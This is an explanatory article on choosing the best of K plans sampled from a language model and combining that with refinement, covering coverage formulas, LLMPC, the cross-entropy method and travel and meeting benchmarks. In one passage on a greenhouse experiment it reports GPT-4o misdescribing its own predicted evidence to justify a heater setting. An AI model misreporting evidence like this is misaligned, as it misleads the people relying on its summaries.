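# Choosing the best of K plans from a language model, and combining that choice with refinement

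## How a language model plans, and what choosing among K plans does

A language model can write a plan on request, such as a week's itinerary, a meeting schedule, or a sequence of forces for a machine to apply. Researchers call a model used this way a planner, and they use "plan" to mean a complete proposed solution. The same request sent twice usually produces two different plans, and on hard tasks many of them break a rule stated in the request.

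Two remedies work without retraining the model. Best-of-K (many papers write best-of-N) means drawing K plans, scoring each with a program and keeping the best-scoring one. Refinement means showing the model an earlier plan, usually with a note of what is wrong with it, and asking for a new one. The two combine easily, but every plan costs money and takes time, so whoever combines them has to decide how many plans should be fresh attempts and how many should be repairs.

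Programmers were the first to try selection at scale. AlphaCode, a system that DeepMind built for programming contests, generated huge numbers of programs per problem and filtered them. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), it performed about as well as the median human competitor in simulated contests. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) then measured the effect of simply repeating attempts on several tasks, including SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from GitHub. A single attempt by the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs. With 250 attempts per bug, at least one attempt worked for 56% of them, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. The 56% figure rests on the assumption that whoever picks among the attempts can run the tests that define a correct fix. The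 models are long out of date, but the arithmetic behind the increase is the same for any model.

### From prompt to plan

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the plan is complete. *LLMPC* (Maher, 2025) describes the planner as three functions applied in turn. The first writes the current state of the task into a prompt, the second samples the tokens, and the third translates the tokens into actions. The sampling step is random, and a small difference there can have large effects. For example, starting an itinerary with Lisbon instead of Porto could change every later flight.

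A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how much chance there is. It divides the scores before the softmax:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

where zᵢ is the score of token i. Take three candidate tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At τ = 1 their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At τ = 0.5 the favourite rises to 0.87 and the outsider drops to under 0.02; at τ = 2 they stand at 0.51 and 0.19. A low temperature therefore gives K plans that look much alike, and a high one gives more variety along with more nonsense.

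At τ = 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token, yet the same prompt often gives different plans. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that sent one prompt 1,000 times to the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. This happens because a server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch, which changes with the load, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives slightly different scores and occasionally swaps the top two tokens. All 1,000 texts agreed for the first 102 tokens, then eight named a birthplace differently from the rest. When the researchers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical.

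Users of the newest models have less control over sampling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to omit temperature from their requests. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs them to remove it whenever reasoning is on, which it always is in GPT-6 Astra. Anyone drawing K plans from these models must either accept the variety that the provider's settings produce or vary the prompt.

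### The selection rule

Selection needs an objective, which is a function that gives each candidate a number. A candidate is one sampled output, usually a plan. The objective may measure the candidate's cost or quality, or count the constraints it breaks. A checker is a program or model that only sorts candidates into valid and invalid, and an exact checker always does so correctly.

For K plans, Maher writes the rule as

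chosen plan = argmin over i = 1, …, K of C(Sᵢ, Aᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is the i-th plan, Sᵢ is the series of states the system would pass through under that plan, and C is the cost. "Argmin" means the plan with the smallest cost, not the smallest cost itself. To apply the rule, one samples K plans, simulates each, computes their costs and keeps the plan with the lowest. In a control task, the machine carries out the first few steps of that plan, then the whole procedure repeats from the machine's new state. An itinerary needs no simulation, so the rule omits S, and C can be the number of broken constraints. If the objective measures quality, the rule takes the maximum instead.

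A checker fits the same rule if valid plans have cost 0 and invalid plans have cost 1. But when all K plans are invalid, a yes-or-no checker ranks them equally, whereas counting broken constraints still identifies the least bad one, which may be worth repairing.

The rule can only pick from plans the model has already produced, and it does not change the model. If the objective is noisy or leaves out something that matters, the rule will sometimes pick the wrong plan. The formulas below assume an objective without such errors.

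### What K draws are worth

Suppose each draw yields a valid plan with probability p, and the draws are independent. One draw fails with probability 1−p, so all K fail with probability (1−p)^K, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

coverage = 1 − (1−p)^K

The term coverage comes from Brown and colleagues, who define it as the share of problems that at least one sample solves. On coding tasks it is usually called pass@k. If each sample succeeds with probability p = 0.2, coverage is 0.20 at K = 1, 0.49 at K = 3 and 0.89 at K = 10. The Kth sample helps only if all the earlier ones failed, so it adds p(1−p)^(K−1) to coverage. The second sample adds 16 percentage points, and the tenth adds fewer than 3.

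In an experiment nobody knows p, so Brown and colleagues estimate coverage from a larger sample. They draw N candidates for a problem, count the R correct ones, and compute

1 − (N−R choose K) / (N choose K)

which is the chance that K candidates picked from the N include a correct one. If 2 of 10 candidates are correct, the estimate for K = 3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. They then average over problems.

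When plans differ in cost and all of them are usable, the quantity of interest is the expected cost of the cheapest. The cheapest of K independent plans costs more than x only if every one of them does. For costs that cannot be negative, the expected minimum is therefore the integral of P(cost > x)^K over all x from zero up. If costs follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, then P(cost > x) = exp(−x/μ). Raising this to the power K gives exp(−Kx/μ), which is again an exponential distribution, now with mean

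expected minimum = μ/K

Two plans halve the expected cost of one. Going from ten to eleven saves less than 1% of μ.

The exponential case favors choosing among K plans because it makes very low-cost plans common. If costs are instead spread evenly between 0 and 2μ, the expected minimum is 2μ/(K+1), so ten draws reduce it to 0.18μ rather than 0.10μ. Most real tasks also have a lowest possible cost, m. If costs above m follow the exponential shape, the expected minimum is m + (μ−m)/K, and extra draws reduce only the second term.

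### Why the average success rate misleads

The coverage formula applies to a single problem. Benchmarks report averages over many problems, and putting an average into the formula overestimates coverage. If half the problems in a set have p = 0.4 and the other half have p = 0, mean success on one draw is 0.2, as before. Ten draws solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so coverage is about 0.50 and stays there however large K grows.

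In a mixed set like this, each failed draw lowers the chance that the next one will succeed. That chance is 20% before the first draw. After three failures it is 7%, because the problem is probably one of the hopeless ones. A planner with an exact checker could therefore stop early and use its remaining draws on another problem.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same difference between single problems and averages in samples from the Pythia family of models on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. On each problem, the shortfall in success (measured as the negative logarithm of the success rate) fell exponentially with the number of draws, K, as the formula predicts. Averaged over the 128 problems, it fell much more slowly, as a power of K. They prove that the spread of difficulty accounts for this. If the density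 of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), the average shortfall shrinks like K^(−b) for large K. A set whose values of p lie evenly between 0 and 0.4 has b = 1, so halving the failures takes twice as many draws. If p were 0.2 on every problem, about three more draws would halve the failures at any K.

The best temperature also depends on K for this reason. Suppose a low temperature gives success rates of 0.4 and 0 on the two halves of the problem set, and a higher temperature gives 0.3 and 0.05. The low temperature is better for a single draw, with an average success rate of 0.20 against 0.18. At K = 10, the higher temperature is better, with at least one successful plan expected for 69% of the problems against 50%.

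How much this matters on real problems is in some dispute. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew up to 13,312 samples per problem from the small model Qwen3-4B on a set of competition mathematics problems. At one temperature, samples after the first 1,024 solved no further problems, after they excluded lucky guesses. Spreading the samples over temperatures from 0 to 1.2 raised coverage by 6.67 percentage points. Their main example is weak evidence, though. The model solved that problem in 2 of 1,024 samples at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9, but even with a true success rate of 2 in 1,024, a set of 1,024 samples would contain no solutions about one time in seven.

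*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) sampled more densely, typically 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, for four models on coding, mathematics and social-reasoning questions. For almost every question, the success rate had a single peak as temperature rose. The paper then computed the best possible mix of temperatures for each K. The mix beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% at some values of K, but much of that advantage disappeared when the single temperature could change with K. If K is fixed, tuning one temperature for that K therefore gets most of the benefit.

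The formula also assumes that the draws are independent, which is often false. If all K plans are identical, drawing K of them gives the same coverage as drawing one. If the K draws are identical half of the time and independent the other half, coverage at p = 0.2 and K = 10 drops from 0.89 to 0.55. The table compares four cases with the same single-draw success probability of 0.2.

| Case | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 10 |
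|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 on every problem, independent draws | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| p spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, independent draws | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| p = 0.4 on half the problems, 0 on the rest, independent draws | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| p = 0.2 on every problem, all draws copies half the time | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.55 |

A single-attempt score of 20% is compatible with every row.

Near-copies are easy to produce by accident. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, let a model finish a competition mathematics problem, then appended the word "Wait" and had it continue, without hinting whether the answer was right. Across four models, 70% to 99% of the answers came back unchanged, which made them of little use as second attempts.

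### Adding refinement

Refinement is meant to make later draws better than early ones by putting an earlier candidate and feedback on it into the prompt. The feedback can be a score, an error message or a list of broken constraints. In Maher's travel-planning experiment, for example, a program checks each proposed itinerary, and the next prompt lists every constraint the itinerary broke.

A round is one cycle of sampling, scoring and selecting. The procedure samples K plans, picks the best, shows it to the model with feedback, and samples K more in the next round. Over T rounds, it samples T × K candidates. It should return the best plan from all rounds, since a revision can easily be worse than the plan it started from. Wu calls independent draws parallel scaling, refinement sequential scaling, and mixtures of the two hybrid.

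Consider a budget of nine plans and an exact checker, with fresh plans succeeding at p = 0.1. Nine fresh draws succeed with probability 1 − 0.9^9, which is 61%. The alternative is three rounds of three, in which the first three plans are fresh and the other six are refinements. If each refined plan succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9^3 × (1−r)^6

For r = 0.2 this is 81%, well above the figure for fresh draws. For r = 0.05, which would mean that the failed plan mostly misleads the model, it is 46%.

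Both schemes start with the same three fresh plans, so they differ only in the chance that the other six all fail, which is (1−r)^6 with refinement and 0.9^6 without it. Refinement breaks even when r = p, however the nine plans are split between fresh and refined. If r varies between refined plans, refinement breaks even when the product of their failure chances, the (1−r) terms, equals (1−p) raised to the number of refined plans.

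A fair comparison of r and p tests refined plans and further fresh plans on the same unsolved problems. Refinement matters only on problems where the first round failed, and those are harder than average. On the mixed set above, fresh plans succeed 20% of the time at first, but a fourth fresh plan succeeds only 7% of the time on problems that the first three plans failed to solve. Refinement with r = 0.1 on those problems would therefore be the better choice, even though its success rate is below the initial 20%.

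The example also assumes that the six refined plans succeed or fail independently. Three revisions of one parent share its layout and probably some of its mistakes. In the extreme case, the three plans in each refined round are identical, so the six amount to two draws. The chance of success at r = 0.2 then falls from 81% to 53%, below the 61% for nine fresh plans. Refinement can therefore raise each plan's success rate and still do worse overall than drawing fresh plans, because the candidates are less diverse.

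### Counting the budget

"Nine plans each" sounds like a fair comparison. It is one of several, and they can disagree about which method wins. The budget is the limit that both methods have to respect, and researchers count it in at least five ways:

- Candidates, the number of plans that the objective scores. This treats a cheap fresh plan and a costly revision as equal.
- Model calls. One call can return several plans if the prompt asks for a list, and a method that has the model write its own feedback makes calls that yield no plan at all.
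- Tokens, read and written. A refinement prompt carries the old plan and the feedback on top of the task, so it is longer.
- Money, which weights tokens by their price. Written tokens usually cost several times as much as read ones.
- Elapsed time. Fresh draws can run side by side, while each round of refinement has to wait for the one before.

The nine-plan example changes most when time is taken into account. Nine fresh draws run in parallel take about as long as the slowest single call. By then, the refining method has finished only its first three plans, which give it a 27% chance of success, and it needs two more rounds of calls to reach 81%. If the deadline allows only one round, fresh draws are the better choice whatever r is. An exact checker is a reason to draw plans one at a time instead, because drawing can stop at the first success. With a limit of nine fresh draws, this takes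 about six calls on average, so a budget that counts calls made differs from one that counts calls allowed.

Anthropic's guide lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read, $40 per million written, and $0.20 per million for text that the server has already processed and cached. If a task description of 5,000 tokens is in the cache, a fresh plan that needs 1,000 tokens of output costs 4.1 cents. A refinement that adds 1,500 uncached tokens of old plan and feedback costs 5.3 cents, about 1.3 times as much. When a refined plan costs c times as much as a fresh one, the break-even point moves from r = p to r = 1 − (1−p)^c. In the nine-plan example, this raises it only modestly, from 10% to just under 13%. If refinements cost twice as much as fresh plans, the break-even point would be 19%, and refinement's clear advantage at r = 0.2 would nearly disappear.

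Brown and colleagues had the same problem when comparing models. With one attempt per bug on SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the bugs and GPT-4o solved 24%. But five DeepSeek attempts per bug solved 29.6% and cost $10.80 in total, compared with a total of $39 for one GPT-4o attempt per bug. They also compared a small Llama 3 model with one about nine times its size, sampling the small model more often so that both used the same number of arithmetic operations. The small model always had higher coverage on three sets of mathematics problems, but the large one almost always did on competitive programming.

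## Steering a spring and scheduling meetings with K plans per round

Maher tried best-of-K and refinement on three problems: pushing a mass on a spring, planning trips around Europe, and scheduling a day of meetings in a city. The method, called LLMPC (large language model predictive control), takes its structure from a standard technique in control engineering. The experiments date from early 2025 and used GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which are far behind today's models. One results table is still relevant to dividing a budget between rounds and plans per round, because it varies both.

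### Model predictive control

A controller decides what a machine does from moment to moment, such as how hard a motor pushes. In principle it could work out every action in advance by finding the sequence with the lowest total cost that respects the machine's limits. This takes a model of the machine, a function f that gives the next state from the current state and action:

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)

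For a long task the calculation is usually too large, so model predictive control replaces it with a series of small ones. The controller measures the current state, finds the best actions for the next H steps, where H is the horizon, and carries out the first few. It then discards the rest of the plan, measures the state again, and makes a new plan. In the spring experiment H is 3 and the controller carries out two actions from each plan, so it plans steps 1 to 3, carries out steps 1 and 2, and then plans steps 3 to 5.

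Frequent measurement limits the damage when f is slightly wrong, because errors build up over only a few steps. It also lets engineers replace a complicated f with a linear approximation around the current state. The drawback of looking only a few steps ahead is that a plan can score well over three steps but leave the machine in a bad position for the fourth.

LLMPC keeps this loop but finds the H actions by best-of-K. The language model proposes K plans for the measured state, and a program simulates each one with f and picks the one with the lowest cost. Maher contrasts this with Tree of Thoughts, an earlier prompting method in which the language model itself predicts the states and picks the best plan. In LLMPC, ordinary code does both, so a plan's score is wrong only if f or the cost function is wrong.

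The program can discard plans that break a limit, such as a maximum force, but all K may break it, so the chosen plan is not guaranteed to be safe. Maher lists this as a limitation of the method.

### The cross-entropy method

Engineers were sampling and scoring plans long before language models could write any. One common way is the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the late 1990s. It treats a plan as a list of numbers and draws each number from a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation. In each round a program draws K plans, simulates them and keeps the M cheapest, which engineers call the elites. It then refits the curves to the elites. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) gives the update for each number a in the plan as

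new mean = (1/M) Σ a

new variance = (1/(M−1)) Σ (a − new mean)²

with both sums running over the elites. Suppose the plan is a single force, the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 5, and the draws are 4, 8, 11 and 17. If 8 and 11 turn out cheapest, the next round draws around 9.5 with a standard deviation of 2.1.

After the last round, some versions carry out the mean of the final curves, as in *LeWorldModel* (2026). Others carry out the best elite plan, as in *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025). The choice matters when there are two kinds of good plan. For example, if half the elites pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the mean plan runs into it.

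The method needs many plans. The planner in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) draws 50 plans in each of 30 rounds, so it runs 1,500 simulations every time the controller replans. Even then, it can settle on a plan that is only locally best, and *LeWorldModel* adds that the method becomes hard to apply when there are many possible actions.

Keeping the best of K plans amounts to one round of the cross-entropy method with a single elite. The main difference is that the cross-entropy method draws its first plans from a bell curve that usually has nothing to do with the task, whereas a language model's first plans already reflect the task description, so it may need far fewer of them. But a language model has no mean or standard deviation for a program to adjust. To move the next round toward the best plan so far, the program has to put that plan in the prompt and ask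 for variations, and it cannot control how much they differ from it. This approach does work for plans that are not lists of numbers, such as itineraries, which cannot be averaged the way forces can.

### Three forces on a spring

In the spring experiment a controller pushes a mass m with a force u against a spring of stiffness k. The prompt gives the dynamics as

v_{t+1} = v_t + (dt/m)(u_t − k·x_t)

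x_{t+1} = x_t + dt·v_t

where x is position, v is velocity and dt is the length of a step. The mass starts at rest at x = 1 and should come to rest at x* = 2. With m = 1 and k = 5, holding it there takes a force of 10.

The objective adds up the distance from the goal at the end of the plan, the leftover velocity and the force used along the way:

C = Q_x(x_{t+H} − x*)² + Q_v(v_{t+H} − v*)² + Σ Q_u·u²

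The Q's are weights and v* is zero. Maher's printed formula doesn't square the velocity term. This is almost certainly a mistake, because without the square the formula would reward the mass for moving backward.

The spring problem has linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, so CVXPY, a Python library for convex optimization, finds the best plan exactly. This makes the problem a good test, because the language model's plans can be compared with the best one. In the first run, GPT-4o-mini proposed five plans at every replanning step. Both controllers brought the mass to the goal, but the language model's plans had a higher cost.

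Maher then solved one planning problem from each of a range of starting states with both methods, and divided the cost of the chosen plan by the exact minimum. The table compares the mean ratios with those expected from independent draws if the amount by which a plan's cost exceeds the minimum followed an exponential distribution. The mean ratio's excess over 1, which is 7.21 for a single plan, would then shrink in proportion to 1/K.

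| Plans K | Measured mean ratio | 1 + 7.21/K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.21 | 8.21 |
| 5 | 2.89 | 2.44 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.72 |
| 15 | 1.30 | 1.48 |

Selection clearly helps, and most of the benefit arrives by the tenth plan. But the excess falls suspiciously steeply between five and ten plans, from 1.89 to 0.42, which is more than fourfold, whereas the exponential case would halve it. A few bad states may be responsible, because a mean of ratios gives great weight to any state where the exact cost is close to zero. The article does not report how many states there were or how much the ratios varied. Another possible reason is that the model wrote all K plans in a single answer, so ten plans are not simply two batches of five.

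The prompt also leaves out part of the objective. It gives the model the dynamics, the current state, the goal position, an allowed range of 0 to 20 for each force, and the instruction to get the spring to the goal. It does not mention that force is penalized or that the mass should arrive at rest. The ratio of 8.21 at K = 1 is therefore partly due to scoring plans on terms missing from the prompt. Some of the gain from selection comes from choosing plans using those terms, and the ratio might have started much lower if the prompt had included them.

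Maher also did not compare the language model with a random sampler. Each plan is only three forces between 0 and 20, and the third cannot affect the final position, because in these equations a force changes the velocity one step later and the position two steps later. A program could draw thousands of random plans in the time a language model takes to write one. The table therefore shows how much selection helps, but not that a language model is a good source of plans for this problem.

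### K plans from one call

The formulas for best-of-K assume K separate draws. LLMPC instead requests a list of K plans in one call. Maher gives two reasons: asking for different plans covers more of the possibilities than repeating the same prompt, and the server processes the prompt only once.

The first reason is a good one here because the spring experiment ran at a temperature of 0.1, at which K separate draws would have been nearly identical. In a list, the model has the earlier plans in its context when it writes the next one and can avoid repeating them. But the plans are then no longer independent, which can also do harm. For example, a model might list constant forces of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. These cover the range, but none of them changes the force partway through, and a longer list of the same kind would not fix that. The coverage formula does not apply to such a list, and five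 plans from one call may be worth more or less than five from separate calls.

The second reason matters little once the server has cached the prompt. With a prompt of 5,000 tokens and three plans of 1,000 tokens each, at Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2, one call for all three plans costs 16 cents, and three separate calls cost 24 cents if the server reads the prompt afresh each time. With the prompt cached, the single call costs 12.1 cents and the separate calls cost 12.3 cents, because nearly all of the cost is for writing the plans. The single call is also slower, because it has to write the plans one after another, while separate calls can run in parallel.

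One of Maher's reviewers objected that the paper did not analyze the overhead of generating several plans per round, which could rule out real-time use. The revised article addressed this with the argument about lists and caching but reported no measurements of tokens, time or money. The same round of review also led to two useful additions, the temperature settings and a comparison with a tree search.

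### Trips, with one plan per round

The first version of the paper did not include scheduling problems. In its second experiment, GPT-4o wrote the video game Flappy Bird, either in one long answer or by repeatedly planning three steps and carrying them out. Both programs worked. The one from the planning loop had more detail, including a game-over screen and restart buttons, but its upper pipes were the wrong way round. Maher compared screenshots of the two programs and did not score or select any plans, so the experiment shows little about best-of-K.

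Later versions replaced the game with problems from Natural Plan, a Google DeepMind benchmark. In a typical trip problem, the model must plan a 21-day trip through ten European cities. The traveler's commitments include a show in Edinburgh on days 1 to 5, a visit to relatives in London on days 12 and 13, a meeting with a friend in Valencia on days 17 and 18, and a wedding in Oslo on the last two days. Only some pairs of cities have direct flights. A day of flying counts toward the stay in both cities, so with nine flights the ten stays must add up to 30 days.

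GPT-4o wrote one itinerary per round at a temperature of 0.2. From the second round on, the prompt contained the current itinerary, the constraints it broke, and advice to consider a different starting city or a different order. One of the worked examples in the prompt has a flight in the wrong direction, which may have hurt the results. Nobody travels between rounds, so the only state that changes is the draft itinerary. This makes the method refinement with K = 1, and model predictive control is more of an analogy.

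A single attempt solved 14.5% of the problems. Three rounds solved 36.3%, five solved 41.3% and seven solved 44.6%, so the later rounds added little. If the arms are comparable, rounds four and five together solved about 8% of the problems still open after three, and rounds six and seven solved about 6% of those still open after five. The failures were concentrated in the long trips, and Maher reports that the method could not solve itineraries of more than eight cities.

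The first jump, from 14.5% to 36.3%, could come from repeated attempts rather than feedback. If every problem had the same 14.5% chance of being solved per attempt, three fresh attempts without feedback would solve 37% of them, five would solve 54%, and seven would solve 67%. These are upper limits because problems differ in difficulty, and the true figure for seven attempts could be far lower. Still, the refined plans never exceed these limits, and the experiment has no arm with repeated fresh attempts to compare them with. It also has no arm that runs the LLMPC prompt for just one round, so part of the first jump may come from a better prompt.

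At the reviewers' request, Maher added Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of partial plans and spends more of its trial runs, or simulations, on branches that have scored well. It solved 42.5% of the trips with 20 simulations and 45% with 40. Maher compares seven rounds of LLMPC with 40 simulations and concludes that LLMPC is computationally more efficient. That comparison favors LLMPC, because 20 simulations had already come within about two points of its best score. Rounds and simulations are also different units, so the table can't show which method did less work without the tokens or time each one took.

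### Meetings, with one or three plans per round

The meeting problems are the only ones in which both K and T vary. Each gives travel times between districts of San Francisco and a list of friends, with each friend's location, available hours and minimum meeting length. In one example with five friends, the day starts in the Marina District at 9:00. Jason is at Union Square from 11:00 to 1:15 and needs 75 minutes, and Betty is at the Embarcadero from 2:00 to 6:15 and needs 90. In the sample solution, the meeting with Betty ends 13 minutes before she has to leave, so a slightly longer journey earlier in the afternoon would break the plan.

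For each round a program assembles a new prompt from these parts:

- the number of the round and the total number of rounds,
- the task,
- the best plan so far,
- feedback from the checking program, which lists the constraints that plan breaks,
- the output format, with K plans separated by dashes.

The fixed instructions that go with it ask for plans that differ in more than detail, for example by meeting friends in a different order. They also suggest ways to revise the current plan: add meetings, reorder them, change their length, or start over with another sequence. When there is no plan yet, the model is told to begin with the first few friends, so the early rounds are partly spent building the schedule, and a run of three rounds may end before everyone is on it. If the model judges its plan to be the best possible, it is told to return that plan unchanged K times, so the number of distinct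 plans can be well below T × K.

GPT-4o ran at a temperature of 0.5. The table adds the number of plans and calls to Maher's success rates.

| Rounds T | Plans per round K | Total plans | Calls | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary prompt) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 52.5% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 55.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 56.5% |
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 59.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 56% |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 9 | 67% |

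Maher concludes that the largest gains come from combining the two, and that harder problems increasingly need both. The last row does stand out, but it also has almost twice as many plans as any other row, which could fully explain the difference.

The rows with nine and ten plans come closest to a controlled comparison. Three rounds of three plans solved 56%, and ten rounds of one plan solved 56.5%, so how the plans were grouped made no visible difference at that budget. For a similar number of calls, nine calls with three plans each solved 67%, against 56.5% for ten calls with one plan each, but those nine calls wrote 27 plans in total.

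Testing whether K matters in its own right would require spending 27 plans in other ways, such as 27 rounds of one plan or a single round of 27. Neither experiment was run, but the one-plan results can be extrapolated. Between five and fifteen rounds, success rose by 0.4 points per extra plan, and at that rate it would reach 64% after 27 rounds. At the rate of the last five rounds, 0.6 points per plan, it would reach 67%, the same as the combined method. Returns usually diminish, so a real run would probably fall short of 67%, and the combined method may well have a true advantage, but the data do not establish one.

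Sampling error adds to the doubt. The article does not give the number of problems, but all six rates are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with 200 problems. On 200 problems, the gap between 59.5% and 67% is 15 problems. If the two runs were independent samples, the standard error of the gap would be about 5 points, so 7.5 points could easily be luck. Both runs used the same kind of problems, and probably the same ones, so a problem-by-problem comparison might be more decisive. The 14.5-point gain over a single attempt is about three standard errors, so it is much less likely to be luck.

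The one-plan arms may also be flawed, because the printed template specifies "3 different possible plans" in one sentence and a variable number of plans in another. Unless Maher edited the first sentence for those runs, the model received contradictory instructions.

In the one-plan runs, fifteen rounds solved only seven percentage points more of the problems than one ordinary attempt, even though a program listed the errors each time. Perhaps the remaining problems were beyond GPT-4o, or perhaps the revisions stayed too close to the plan in the prompt. If the revisions were too similar, asking for three different plans at once would help. Testing 15 fresh attempts per problem would have helped distinguish these explanations. Monte Carlo tree search seems to have levelled off too, with 60.3% for 20 simulations and 60.5% for 40.

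The nine- and ten-plan rows are probably the most useful part of the table for someone with a similar task. Three plans per call did as well as one per call and needed three rounds of waiting instead of ten. That is a reason to ask for several plans per round when time is short, and it doesn't depend on how the last row is interpreted.

### Later versions of the loop

Later work has extended LLMPC's loop more than it has checked the reported results. The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) restates the method with two changes. Its algorithm calls the model K separate times, and its spring prompt states the cost function. Both changes address weaknesses in the original experiment, but the survey does not rerun that experiment, so their effect is unknown.

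The most direct test against the cross-entropy method is in *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Its system includes a world model, a neural network that predicts what a robot's camera will see after an action described in words, such as "move 0.6 left and 1.7 down". A language model receives images of the current situation and the goal, and writes K plans. The world model predicts where each plan leads, and a program computes the squared distance between the prediction and the goal in the network's internal representation. The language model receives only these distances as feedback and writes K new plans. After T rounds, the robot carries out the plan with the smallest distance, and in some tasks the procedure then repeats.

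The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, except in the last row, which gives a score for how well the chosen actions match recordings of real robots. The number of simulated plans per task is in brackets.

| Task | Cross-entropy method | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 95.8 (9,000) | 100.0 (90) | 91.3 (8) |
| PointMaze | 56.2 (9,000) | 31.2 (90) | 26.1 (24) |
| RoboCasa, reaching | 40.6 (54,000) | 53.1 (80) | 17.4 (96) |
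| DROID score | 40.2 (4,500) | 36.2 (40) | 44.7 (48) |

On Wall, a simple navigation task, GPT-6 Astra wrote eight plans in a single round, with no refinement, and came within five points of a method that simulated 9,000 plans. This strongly supports the idea that a language model's first plans can replace much blind search. On PointMaze, another navigation task, both language models did far worse than the cross-entropy method. Song and colleagues see room for improvement on tasks that need precise control.

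The other two rows are harder to interpret. The standard error for the cross-entropy method on RoboCasa is 8.7 points, which corresponds to 32 trials, so Claude's lead there could be 17 successes against 13. GPT-6 Astra's three percentages fit 23 trials each. K and T also differ between cells (Claude had three rounds of 30 plans on Wall and two rounds of 20 on DROID), so these results separate the effects of sampling and refinement no better than the meeting table does. The count of simulated plans also leaves out the calls to a frontier language model, which take much more compute than this world model's predictions, and the paper does not compare the two planners' total compute or time.

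More candidates are not always better in such loops. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for text-based household and science tasks that scored actions by their predicted outcomes. Its single-trial success rate was highest with up to eight candidates per step, and lower with one or sixteen.

In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) had GPT-4o control the air temperature in a small, real greenhouse with a heater, a fan and a live plant. The target temperature changed over time. In some runs GPT-4o set the controls directly, and in others it could first try out several settings on a predictive model. With a predictor it used a wider range of heater settings, but it did not reliably track the target more closely. The version with a neural network predictor was among the most accurate, while versions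 with two other predictors gave middling results.

One of their examples suggests a reason. The target was 30°C, the greenhouse was at 27°C, and the prompt prioritized low fan use over accuracy. GPT-4o tried four heater settings on the neural network, all with the fan off. The predicted temperature was 30.08°C at full power and 28.93°C at 80% power. GPT-4o chose 80%, and its summary of the evidence wrongly described that setting as the closest to the target. Its stated reason was that full power might overshoot and require cooling later. That is a sensible worry, but the predicted overshoot was less than a tenth of a degree. In LLMPC, a program makes this choice, and it would have picked full power if its cost function were the distance from the target.

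## Travel planning with up to 800 candidates per problem

Maher's experiments stopped at 27 plans per problem and did not test repeated fresh attempts. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) gave best-of-K, refinement and a mixture of the two called Mind Evolution the same limit of 800 candidates per problem on three planning tasks. Mind Evolution solved the most problems on all three. The second-best method varied by task, and refinement cost between 6 and 32 times as much as best-of-K.

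Most of the runs used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. Newer models do well on parts of these benchmarks in a single attempt, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. The differences between the three methods and the reasons for their costs are still useful.

### TravelPlanner and Natural Plan

TravelPlanner is a set of requests for trips of three, five or seven days in the United States. In the version that Lee and colleagues used, the prompt already lists the available transport, rooms, restaurants and attractions, so the model only has to choose among them. One request is for a three-day trip from Chicago to Albany for two people, with a budget of $2,300. They want a place to themselves where they can smoke, and they will not drive. A single attempt at this problem went $114 over budget. The best-of-K plan began with a taxi ride of nearly 13 hours, which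 was not among the options. Refinement picked an apartment with a minimum stay of 30 nights, but Mind Evolution found a valid plan.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the benchmark's 13 rules. Five cover what the traveler may ask for: budget, house rules, room type, cuisine and means of transport. The other eight are "commonsense" rules, which the request does not mention. For example, a plan must not repeat a restaurant, must include lodging for every night before the last day, and must respect each room's minimum stay. A plan fails if it breaks any of the 13 rules.

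The other two tasks are the trip and meeting problems from Natural Plan, which Maher also used. There are 1,600 trip problems with three to ten cities and 1,000 meeting problems with one to ten friends. In some meeting problems, no schedule includes every friend, so the aim is to meet as many as possible. Lee and colleagues left out Natural Plan's third task, finding a free slot in several people's calendars, because a program can try every slot.

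### How a program scores a plan and writes feedback

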